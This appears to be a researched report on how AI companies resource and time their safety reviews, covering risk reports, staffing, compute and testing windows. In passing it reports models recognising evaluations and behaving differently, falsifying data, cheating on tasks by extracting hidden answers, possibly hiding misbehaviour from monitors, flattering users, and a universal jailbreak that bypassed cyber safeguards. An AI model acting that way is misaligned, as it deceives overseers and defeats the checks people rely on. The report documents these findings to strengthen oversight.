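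Google DeepMind requires the full threshold assessment only before a model's first external release. Google could use a model extensively before then, though Google DeepMind says it manages risks and tests various versions throughout development. Once a model reaches the tracked level for misalignment, staff must periodically reassess it, including its high-risk internal uses.

Unreleased models can also do harm outside the company, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is more likely to come from the company's own use of them than from customers' use. Employees may give a model access to code, computing power and the training of its successors, which no customer can offer. Anthropic also reviews models before deploying them internally.

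### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's 186-page report covers its models up to July 2026. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic tries to show that the risk of catastrophe is low, using several arguments that could partly make up for one another's weaknesses. It argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment. It also expects its monitoring and other controls to stop most of the harm that might still arise.

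The argument about missed misalignment is the hardest to make. Anthropic supports it with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an examination of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of their behavior. Each alone supports only conclusions such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely", but only if they don't share a blind spot. A model that recognized tests and behaved well in them could distort both the direct tests and the record of earlier models. Anthropic lists models' more widespread awareness of testing as a limitation.

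Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and put less weight on the safeguards or on training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

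A safety argument based on a model's limited capabilities weakens as models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk, so another report could reach the same reassuring conclusion after the danger had grown. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic itself found and disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to the blog post on the report. It also raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

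The review also had limits. Its three authors worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their assessment as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but removed nothing, and the authors did not change their conclusions.

On 15 October 2026, five days before METR published its review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access", which changed the terms for later reviews. Anthropic said it wanted outside evaluators to understand its systems about as well as the company does. The announcement addressed the shortage of evidence behind METR's criticisms, though it was not a reply to them.

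METR had more information for its next review, which covered the risk that models might automate research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the same section of Anthropic's previous report, from February, and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research between the two reports, so its two ratings measure the risk against slightly different thresholds.

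## Staff, money and computing power

Carrying out nearly 2,500 product reviews a year or writing a 186-page risk report takes many people a great deal of time, and testing a frontier model also takes a lot of computing power. Staff who do this work have told researchers for years that they don't have enough colleagues, time or money. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, because companies publish few figures to check these accounts against.

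### What practitioners report

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of how people in industry handle responsible AI. More than 120 reported that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development.

Many of the studies describe severely understaffed teams. Designers, policy specialists and staff who deal with users are especially scarce, and those a company hires often have little job security. Engineers and data scientists could run more of the tests, but managers tend to assign them to the main model first. The responsible-AI staff then take on work outside their jobs, which many researchers identified as a major cause of burnout. Some practitioners said that colleagues avoided responsible-AI work because other projects offered better resources, so a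 shortage of staff can make it harder to recruit more.

Responsible-AI staff usually have to work within a schedule and budget set by the product or model team. In studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said they had time only for shallow bias checks. Senior managers often resisted their proposals when these would cost money or delay a launch. In two other recent studies, teams wanted outside specialists to help evaluate a model but couldn't afford them or coordinate schedules with them.

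More than 120 of the studies also found that even people whose job included responsible AI often lacked the training to do it properly. In one study from 2023, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding which ones suited their system, then used the results to argue that the model was fair. Hiring more people would not fix this unless the company also trained them.

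Deng and colleagues found that start-ups have even more trouble than large companies. People at small firms told researchers that they understood why bias testing mattered, but the business had to survive first, and they had no dedicated team to hand the work to. It's unclear whether this applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are young and move fast but have far more money than an ordinary start-up. The review lists both among the companies researchers should study next. It also notes that most existing work covers older kinds of machine learning rather than generative AI. Its findings are therefore better evidence about responsible-AI teams than about frontier safety teams.

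The figure of 120 counts papers rather than companies or people, so a study counts the same whether two interviewees complained or twenty did. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can show how a shortage affects someone's work, but not how common the shortage is. Frustrated employees may be more willing to talk, although confidentiality agreements keep some of them quiet.

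The participants are also mostly Western, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. The review gives the share of studies with American participants as about 80% in one place and about 38% in another, so the size of the imbalance is unclear. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had previously published studies like those they reviewed. This could make them gentler on large companies, though their main finding is unflattering to Microsoft and its competitors.

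In earlier studies, fairness testing often depended on one motivated employee or happened only after a public embarrassment. Since 2023, many practitioners have described established testing procedures at their companies. Employers have created jobs such as responsible-AI engineer and AI ethics specialist, and some now include safety documentation in employees' performance goals.

Much of this comparison is between different groups of people interviewed several years apart, and the groups may have differed from the start. Vaast avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They described a broad shift toward treating AI ethics as important.

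A responsible AI team can grow and still fall behind when the company's product teams grow faster. For example, if a company doubles its reviewers from five to ten while its product engineers increase from 100 to 400, the number of engineers per reviewer doubles from 20 to 40.

### Asking product teams for time and money

In most technology companies, a product manager decides what a product team works on and finds the time and people for it. A responsible-AI specialist who wants a test done may therefore have to persuade the product manager to assign staff and time to it.

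*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes how this worked before many of today's review procedures existed. The researchers interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI, according to *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. They had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. One of the four authors worked at Google Research.

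Colleagues were mostly friendly toward the ethics staff but did not provide a budget for their work. The staff needed, for example, money to replace or relabel a faulty dataset, or a few people's time to run a fairness evaluation. If nobody had set resources aside, they tried to persuade the product team to use its own. One specialist avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training the model, when a major change would threaten the launch date.

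Ethics staff found it harder to persuade others because they were expected to supply numbers. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that its platform was causing harm and that slowing it down would cost less than leaving it alone, but he never saw evidence that strong. Reorganization also gave him three bosses in three months, and such changes broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on.

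A director at another large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He said small teams could not keep auditing every product. His point about capacity was fair, but academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the business for racial bias in its algorithms.

Some companies already had a better arrangement, in which the product team filled in an impact assessment early on. For a sensitive use such as criminal sentencing, the ethics staff could then stay involved throughout development and might have more resources and authority, Stanford HAI reports. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review also gives the central office a role before the product team has finished its work.

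*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people in the United States, conducted between February and July 2023. They came from eight companies, five of which had between 80,000 and 300,000 employees. At some of the companies, product teams had to complete a formal responsible-AI review before release, much as they did for privacy and security.

Required reviews gave the ethics staff more influence, but product teams still made most of the final decisions. At a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist joined the work on a major product three months before launch. The scientist was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," and instructed to do what was possible in the time.

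The same scientist described product teams that did not give ethics staff access to a version of the product that behaved like the public one. To test it realistically, the staff had to write software that collected its answers from the outside. This is one person's account, so it can't show how often this happens. But access is a resource too, and a large team without a realistic version to test may learn less than one person who has it.

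Ethics staff had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. Measuring a problem need not disturb the product, but fixing it may mean removing a feature or delaying a release. Extra staff might therefore produce more test results without many more changes to the product. The study's title, a play on "minimum viable product" (the simplest version a company can launch), refers to ethics work that survives because it also serves some other purpose, such as complying with the law, improving the product or calming a public controversy.

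Many of the 26 interviewees worried about their jobs, and several lost them shortly before or after the interviews. One company laid off a senior AI ethics employee and informally turned to a volunteer to continue part of the work. Five interviewees did their ethics work as contractors or volunteers.

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs, with funding from Google. Some of the interviewees, usually at larger and more specialized companies, assumed that other teams had already made sure the AI was safe to use. One trusted that his colleagues had approved it. Many thought the important ethical decisions belonged to more senior managers, and that their own job was to uphold the rules those managers had set.

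The ethics staff in the earlier interviews were trying to persuade product managers, while some product managers believed that the ethics staff or senior management were handling the matter. A large central team could make this worse, because it gives everyone else a reason to assume that somebody is checking.

In the survey, 46% of respondents named a lack of resources or tools as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, and 39% named a lack of training. The most common obstacle, named by 77%, was that nobody had made clear what "responsible" meant. Yet 27% reported no obstacles, which is inconsistent with the 77% figure unless some respondents chose both answers. Only about half the respondents described themselves as product managers, and many worked in fields such as manufacturing and retail, so these percentages aren't specific to large technology companies.

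In Smith and colleagues' survey, only 14% of respondents had carried out red teaming or similar tests, which are among the more expensive kinds, while 47% had taken steps to protect private data. Smith and colleagues report that red teaming was about 14 times more likely at companies with a policy on generative AI, but this figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of probabilities. If 5% of people at companies without a policy did red teaming, an odds ratio of 14 would mean about 42% did at companies with one, or about 8.5 times as many. The survey also can't show that the policy caused the testing, because a company that worries about AI risks may well pay for both.

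The interviews from 2023 and earlier are now partly out of date. Deng and colleagues' review confirms that time pressure and low priority persisted into 2025, but it also describes far more dedicated jobs and routine procedures than Ali and colleagues found. At Microsoft, pre-release review no longer depends on a specialist asking for it. The company also reports that 99% of employees have completed its latest conduct training, which covers responsible AI, and that a program for its data scientists has held more than 45 sessions on the subject since January 2026, with over 4,000 attendees. Microsoft has clearly spent money on awareness, but training figures don't measure whether its reviewers have enough hours for each case.

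### How many people work on safety

Microsoft has published some of the clearest staffing numbers. In May 2023 it had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023). Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, said it needed to hire more people and move more people to the work full-time. By the end of the year the total was 400, more than half of them full-time, according to The Star's *Microsoft boosts responsible AI team from 350 to 400 personnel* (2024).

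The total rose by only 14%, but the number of full-time staff rose by at least 55%, from 129 to more than 200. The additions included existing employees and new hires. Microsoft had about 221,000 employees in June 2023, according to its annual report, so 200 full-time specialists would be fewer than one in a thousand.

The reported figures for Google and Meta are older and cover narrower groups. In May 2021 Marian Croak, a Google vice president, said at a Wall Street Journal event that her responsible-AI research team would double to 200 people over the coming years. Meta's Responsible Innovation team, which examined the possible harms of new products, had roughly two dozen people when the company disbanded it in September 2022, according to the Journal.

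The most recent estimate for the AI laboratories comes from a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's online summary of the column, roughly 373 people worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people the four companies employed. OpenAI had around 200 of the safety staff and xAI two or three, leaving about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

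*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a far lower estimate for the previous year, listing 15 full-time technical safety researchers at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind, out of 604 worldwide. The author set out to count teams that do technical safety research full-time, working partly from published research agendas and papers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had given a similar number for the company in August 2024, when he told Fortune that departures had cut its AGI safety staff from about 30 to about 16.

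| Company | Date | Number | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | May 2023 | Nearly 350, of whom 129 full-time | Anyone working on responsible AI, including part-time |
| Microsoft | End of 2023 | 400, more than half full-time | The same |
| Google | May 2021 | 200 planned | Responsible-AI research team |
| Meta | September 2022 | Roughly two dozen | Responsible Innovation team |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | 30 | Full-time technical safety researchers, estimated |
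| OpenAI | 2025 | 15 | Full-time technical safety researchers, estimated |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | About 200 | Full-time safety staff, by Olson's count |
| Google DeepMind and Anthropic | March 2026 | About 170 together | Full-time safety staff, worked out from Olson's count |

OpenAI's two figures differ by a factor of 13. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap, though the company may also have hired many people in between. Researchers who study how to make future models honest belong in both counts, but people who investigate misuse of ChatGPT or build the filters that block harmful requests would probably appear only in the broader one.

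The 3.4% also depends on the comparison group. The 11,000 employees include people in sales, law and administration. If only a third of them built or studied models, the safety staff would equal about 10% of that group. The total may also be out of date. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that staff counts for OpenAI and Anthropic appear only occasionally and can be months old when reported. At a company that doubles in size every year, a total from six months ago is nearly 30% too low.

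### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Safety research on large models uses the same scarce chips as training new ones. To find out whether a training method makes models more honest, researchers may have to train several versions and run thousands of tests on each, which even a large team can't do without chips.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher, led the team.

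The words "so far" made the promise smaller than it may sound. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023 and reserved 20,000 for the full four years. If its total then tripled every year, the reserved chips would be about 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two. The 20% could also mean an amount to use up over the four years, which would average 5% of the original computing power per year.

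Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A few days later, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, some of whom also said that OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the share.

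Leike spoke publicly and from direct experience, but he gave no figure. Fortune's unnamed sources said OpenAI had fallen far short. Their accounts fit Leike's, and together they are good evidence that the team got much less than its members expected. The evidence that OpenAI broke the promise as written is weaker, because the team closed after ten months and the company had more than three years left to provide the rest.

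That summer, in a reply to questions from US senators, OpenAI wrote that the 20% had always been meant for safety work across the whole company, not for one team. The original announcement gives this some support, because OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. But the broader reading also makes the promise much easier to keep. For example, a filter that checks ChatGPT conversations for harmful content uses computing power all day. If OpenAI counts that as safety work, it could get closer to 20% without giving its researchers any more chips.

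More recent evidence on spending is limited. Olson wrote in March 2026 that investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error beside spending on more powerful systems, but she based this on a rough estimate of staffing. Staff share is a poor guide to spending share because a team that trains large models can spend far more on chips than on salaries. Safety's share of spending could therefore be well below 3.4%, or above it if the company counts the cost of running safeguards in its products.

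A safety team's budget would not show the delays that safety measures cause for other teams. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused one form of training for two weeks, which delayed the teams developing its next models.

### Why headcounts mislead

Microsoft's 2023 count of 350 people working on responsible AI could represent very different amounts of work, because about 220 of them had other duties. If each of those 220 spent one day a week on responsible AI, the group was equivalent to about 173 full-time employees. If each spent half the week on it, the group was equivalent to nearly 240.

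Some companies embed safety staff in product or research teams instead of placing them in a separate central team. An engineer who spends most of the week making an agent resistant to hidden instructions may have an ordinary product job title, so an outsider searching for safety staff would miss her. A company can therefore shrink its official safety team by moving people into product groups where they do the same work, or enlarge it by giving existing employees new titles.

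A count of employees would also miss outside help. Microsoft uses outside firms to test its systems and has a red-teaming alliance with 18 universities on six continents. The count may also leave out contractors and volunteers, although they did some of the ethics work that Ahlawat and colleagues studied.

Even an accurate headcount would not show how much work each person has. A team of 50 that reviews only the riskiest products could be better staffed for its workload than a team of 400 that reviews everything. Dividing Microsoft's 2,500 recent reviews by its 400 people from 2023 gives about six reviews per person per year, but the two figures are more than two years apart, and many of the 400 may never review a product. Reviews also range from an afternoon's work to weeks of testing.

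### What a company would have to publish

A company that wanted to show its teams were well resourced could do so with a fairly short set of figures:

- Staff time in full-time equivalents, separated into rule-writing, product review, testing and long-term research. It should include embedded staff and contractors, keep the same definitions every year, and give the number of people building AI on the same date.
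- The number of reviews in each risk category, the typical hours spent on each, and how many arrived too late for major changes.
- Safety's share of computing power, with research, pre-release testing and safeguards in released products listed separately.
- Requests for staff, chips, data or test access that managers refused or delayed.

Disclosing refused requests for more resources would be especially useful. Nobody knows the correct ratio of safety staff to engineers, and it probably differs between a company that makes office software and one that trains frontier models. A refused request at least shows that someone close to the work thought the team needed more. Some requests deserve refusal, so the company would also need to give its reasons, and staff would have to be able to ask without harming their careers.

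Companies that don't want competitors to learn how many chips they have could publish percentages instead of totals and let an outside auditor check the records. To do this for its 20% promise, OpenAI would have had to state at the start how much computing power it had secured, what counted as safety work and how much computing power it would provide each year.

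## How much time review gets

How much a review can find depends partly on the testing window, which is the time between evaluators' first access to a near-final model and the model's release. Companies often leave the length of this window out of their reports, so the evidence comes from scattered remarks in system cards, from outside evaluators and from staff who spoke to journalists.

The time between a tester's first access to a model and the model's release is usually longer than the test itself. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, tested it for three weeks and sent OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, four weeks after METR first received it, so OpenAI had six days to act on the results.

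### Testing windows since 2023

Most of the review windows below come from miclchen's compilation *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the source for the Astra entry. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which both appear several times, are government bodies. SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

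| Model | Release | Who tested | Time | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI's testers | About six months | Press report |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Google's technical report |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI staff | About a week | Press report, unnamed employees |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside red teamers | About ten weeks before launch | Inferred from dates in the system card |
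| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Evaluator's report |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | System card |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week | Evaluator's report |
| o3 | April 2025 | OpenAI staff and outside groups | "Just days" | Press report, eight unnamed people |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Evaluator's report |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Four weeks' access, three weeks' work | Evaluator's report |
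| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | A week or less | System card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Evaluator's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week | System card |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | System card |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | System card |

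The table has gaps. METR (2026) and SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI gave it to a limited group of organisations on 26 June 2026, but neither reports how many days it had for testing. The compilation has no entry for Meta, and its only entry for Google is from 2024.

The time outside evaluators get to test a model has not shrunk steadily. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and four weeks with GPT-5 a year later, while Apollo had three days with Astra in 2026. The entries are good evidence that evaluators often get about a week, but they only weakly support the claim that this time is still getting shorter. The biggest drop is from GPT-4's six months, but that figure is for a long period of testing at OpenAI, while the later figures are for the time individual groups got.

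Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests of severe risks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found no company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. Among the access periods since 2024 with exact dates, only GPT-5's was that long.

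When a test ends also matters. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before its release, so OpenAI would have had only three days to deal with a serious finding made on the last day. SecureBio had little more time than METR for its tests of GPT-5.5, but it finished them on 9 April 2026, and the title page of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated 23 April. That gave OpenAI two weeks to respond.

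### The disputes over GPT-4o and o3

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. Employees told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

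OpenAI's system card describes a much longer process, in which outside red teamers used successive versions from early March to late June. The accounts are compatible, because the Post described OpenAI's own tests for catastrophic risks, while the red teamers looked for a wider range of problems and started with unfinished versions. The red teaming would not have given OpenAI's staff more time for their own tests.

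The Financial Times report on o3, a model trained to reason step by step, drew on eight people familiar with the matter. They told the newspaper in April 2025 that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). A tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A test lasting a few days would have missed them unless the testers already knew where to look.

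OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group also formally reviewed the results and concluded that o3 did not reach the High threshold in any of the three risk areas.

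Not every tester had only days, since METR had three weeks. But METR still considered its evaluation short and expected that more effort would produce higher scores, according to an extract in Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest models*. The system card gives the length as 15 days, which matches the three weeks if OpenAI counted working days.

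In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said its arrangement with outside testers involved "fairly short notice" and "very rapid turnaround".

### The pace of releases

OpenAI released twice as many flagship models in the first eight months or so of 2026 as in the whole of 2023. The increase at Anthropic was smaller. This count leaves out smaller models and minor updates:

| Company | 2023, whole year | 2026, to early September |
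|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2: GPT-4 (March), GPT-4 Turbo (November) | 4: GPT-5.4 (March), GPT-5.5 (April), GPT-5.6 Sol (June), GPT-6 Astra (September) |
| Anthropic | 3: Claude (March), Claude 2 (July), Claude 2.1 (November) | At least 4: Opus 4.6 (February), Mythos Preview (April, selected organisations only), Opus 4.7 (April), Mythos 5 (summer) |

Nearly eight months separated OpenAI's two releases in 2023. The last three releases in the table came 64 and 69 days apart, which is more than nine weeks each time. A test of 20 working days takes four weeks, so it would fit in either gap and leave time for repairs. The pace of flagship releases alone can't explain why Apollo had three days with Astra.

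Smaller launches make the schedule tighter. Between 23 April and 29 September 2026, OpenAI published safety documentation for six launches: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, the changes described in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), Astra, two smaller GPT-6 models, and its always-on agents, called dots. They were 32 days apart on average. A team that spent 20 working days testing each one, one after another, would have about four days between tests.

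### What testers lose when time is short

Testers with little time do less to draw out what a model can do. An agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in steps. After its six days with o1-preview, METR reported that the model had done no better than the best public models METR had tested, but that METR could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Small changes to the scaffold had raised the scores considerably, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

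Testers who have one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. They can run existing benchmarks and try known attacks, but they usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one or repeat one that broke. Apollo, for example, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on schedule.

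Some of the most revealing tests take a long time to prepare. Before testing how much a model could help with a biological weapon, testers can train it further on specialised data, because ordinary prompting may not reveal everything it can do. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI responded that no standard required such training.

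Apollo reported low rates of misbehaviour for Astra but warned that they were weak evidence of the model's true inclinations, because the window for testing was short and Astra often suspected it was being tested. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its written reasoning, Astra showed that it suspected a test in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. With more time, Apollo could have tried to build scenarios that Astra did not recognise as tests.

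#### Testing a different version

Testers who start early may examine a model that differs from the one the public gets. For example, METR received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before release. A former OpenAI technical employee called testing such versions bad practice, while OpenAI said they were almost identical to the final models. Both could be right about different releases, because a late change might affect only the model's tone or might remove a safeguard.

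A longer window can make this problem worse, because the company has more time to change the model after testing begins. To solve it, a company could give evaluators an early version to develop their tests on, then a few days with the final version to repeat the most important tests. METR had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version with its safeguards removed, and access to the model's unedited reasoning.

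That kind of access can partly make up for a short review. An evaluator who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers needs fewer attempts to get a reliable measurement. But using the access also takes time. Apollo could see Astra's reasoning at high volume for two of its three days, and had to compare Astra's results on test awareness with those of GPT-5.5 because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. AISI, which also tested Astra, did not complete its tests of how well monitors could catch the model misbehaving during long tasks, and said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

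#### Fixing a problem and testing again

AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak bypassed the safeguards on every malicious cyber request AISI tried. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said other outside testers had confirmed that the final configuration blocked every verified serious cyber jailbreak. AISI did not get to check that configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked.

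According to The Decoder, a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from checking the revised safeguards. A longer window might have let AISI and the company fix the problem, but this isn't a clear case of testers running out of time. It does show why a schedule needs room for a second test, since without one the company releases new safeguards that the testers who broke the first set haven't tried to break.

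#### Late documentation

System cards and model cards can also come out after the model does. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google called the early release experimental, but people were already using the model without a published account of its safety tests. The card was short and initially gave little detail about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI took longer with GPT-4o, publishing its system card in August 2024, almost three months after launch.

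Documentation for flagship models has become more timely. Google published the model card for Gemini 3 Pro on launch day in November 2025, and OpenAI also published Astra's system card on launch day. But documentation is often unfinished at launch. OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 card the day after launch. Within three weeks of Astra's launch, it had added limitations to the card's alignment section, removed a comparison chart and corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test. Publishing the changes openly is better than leaving the errors in place, but people who consulted the Astra card in its first week saw some wrong numbers.

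#### Problems that extra days won't solve

Cheating made it difficult for METR to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

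More runs would narrow that margin but would not settle how to count the cheating. METR also wanted to know whether models were learning to hide bad behaviour from the company's monitors. It wrote that no traditional pre-release test, however long, could establish this, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### What happens when submissions double

For ordinary products, the number of cases matters more than the time allowed for reviewing any one model. Microsoft's nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews in a year come to about 10 per working day. Microsoft does not publish how many reviewers handle them. If, for illustration, 20 reviewers each spent 8 hours a day on nothing else, they would have 160 hours a day, or about 16 person-hours per review.

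If submissions double to 20 a day and launch dates stay fixed, each review gets 8 hours, half the previous time. The number of completed reviews also doubles, so an annual report that gives only that number would not show the cut in time per review.

If launch dates can move, the reviewers can keep spending 16 hours on each case, but a queue forms because they finish 10 cases a day while 20 arrive. After 20 working days, 200 cases are waiting, and a product team that submits a new one must wait another 20 working days. Product managers would soon notice that delay, but might not notice a shallower review. This may be one reason practitioners complain more about rushed reviews than about long queues.

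The team could also sort the cases by risk. If 15 of the 20 daily submissions are simple and take 4 hours each, 100 hours remain for the other five. Those get 20 hours each, more than any case got before the increase. This approach depends on sorting the cases correctly, and at Microsoft the sorting starts with the product team's own answers.

Companies postpone launches when they have a strong enough reason. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google had missed three release deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro by August 2026. Three engineers at Google DeepMind blamed the company's failure to prioritise coding ability, and one of them described working 60-hour weeks. Such a delay doesn't necessarily help safety testers, because developers may keep changing the model until just before the new date.

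### The case that shorter review can be good enough

Companies can reasonably argue that the testing window understates their work. Much of it begins earlier, on versions that no outside evaluator sees. OpenAI's August warning about Astra's cyber capabilities came nearly four weeks before the model's release. Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks attacking successive versions of GPT-5. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so its testing wasn't independent, but it could still find faults.

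Experienced testers also work faster, because an evaluator who has tested OpenAI's last three models already has the tasks, the software and an idea of what usually goes wrong. In its progress report for June to August 2025, METR describes its GPT-5 evaluation as a big step forward, partly because an AI system reviewed the model's reasoning and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading.

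Automation lets a company fit more testing into each day. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took past conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the last reply, and checked the results automatically. OpenAI says it also spent more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip, and 2,000 of them running day and night would take about two weeks to complete the search.

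Adding chips speeds up only the review work that can run in parallel. Someone still has to notice an odd result, work out its cause, write a better test and wait for the developers' fix, and each step depends on the one before. GPT-4's testers needed two months to find some of its dangerous capabilities, but once these were known, a later team could test for them in an afternoon. Tooling therefore saves more time on familiar risks than on new ones.

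Small updates also need less review. If a company changes only a chatbot's tone, repeating every weapons test would take time away from reviewing riskier products. OpenAI (2026) treats most safety results for GPT-5.5 as good evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computing power for each answer. It tests the Pro version separately where it judges that the extra computing power could change the risk.

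A change that looks small can have large effects. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later wrote that its standard tests had looked good but that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

#### Learning from gradual release

OpenAI learned how serious that problem was from the public's reaction, and the argument for gradual release is based on discoveries like this. Real users ask for things that testers never thought of, and connect a model to tools and data that the lab doesn't have. On this view, a company learns more from two weeks with a few thousand customers than from two more weeks of internal testing, if it watches closely and can withdraw the model.

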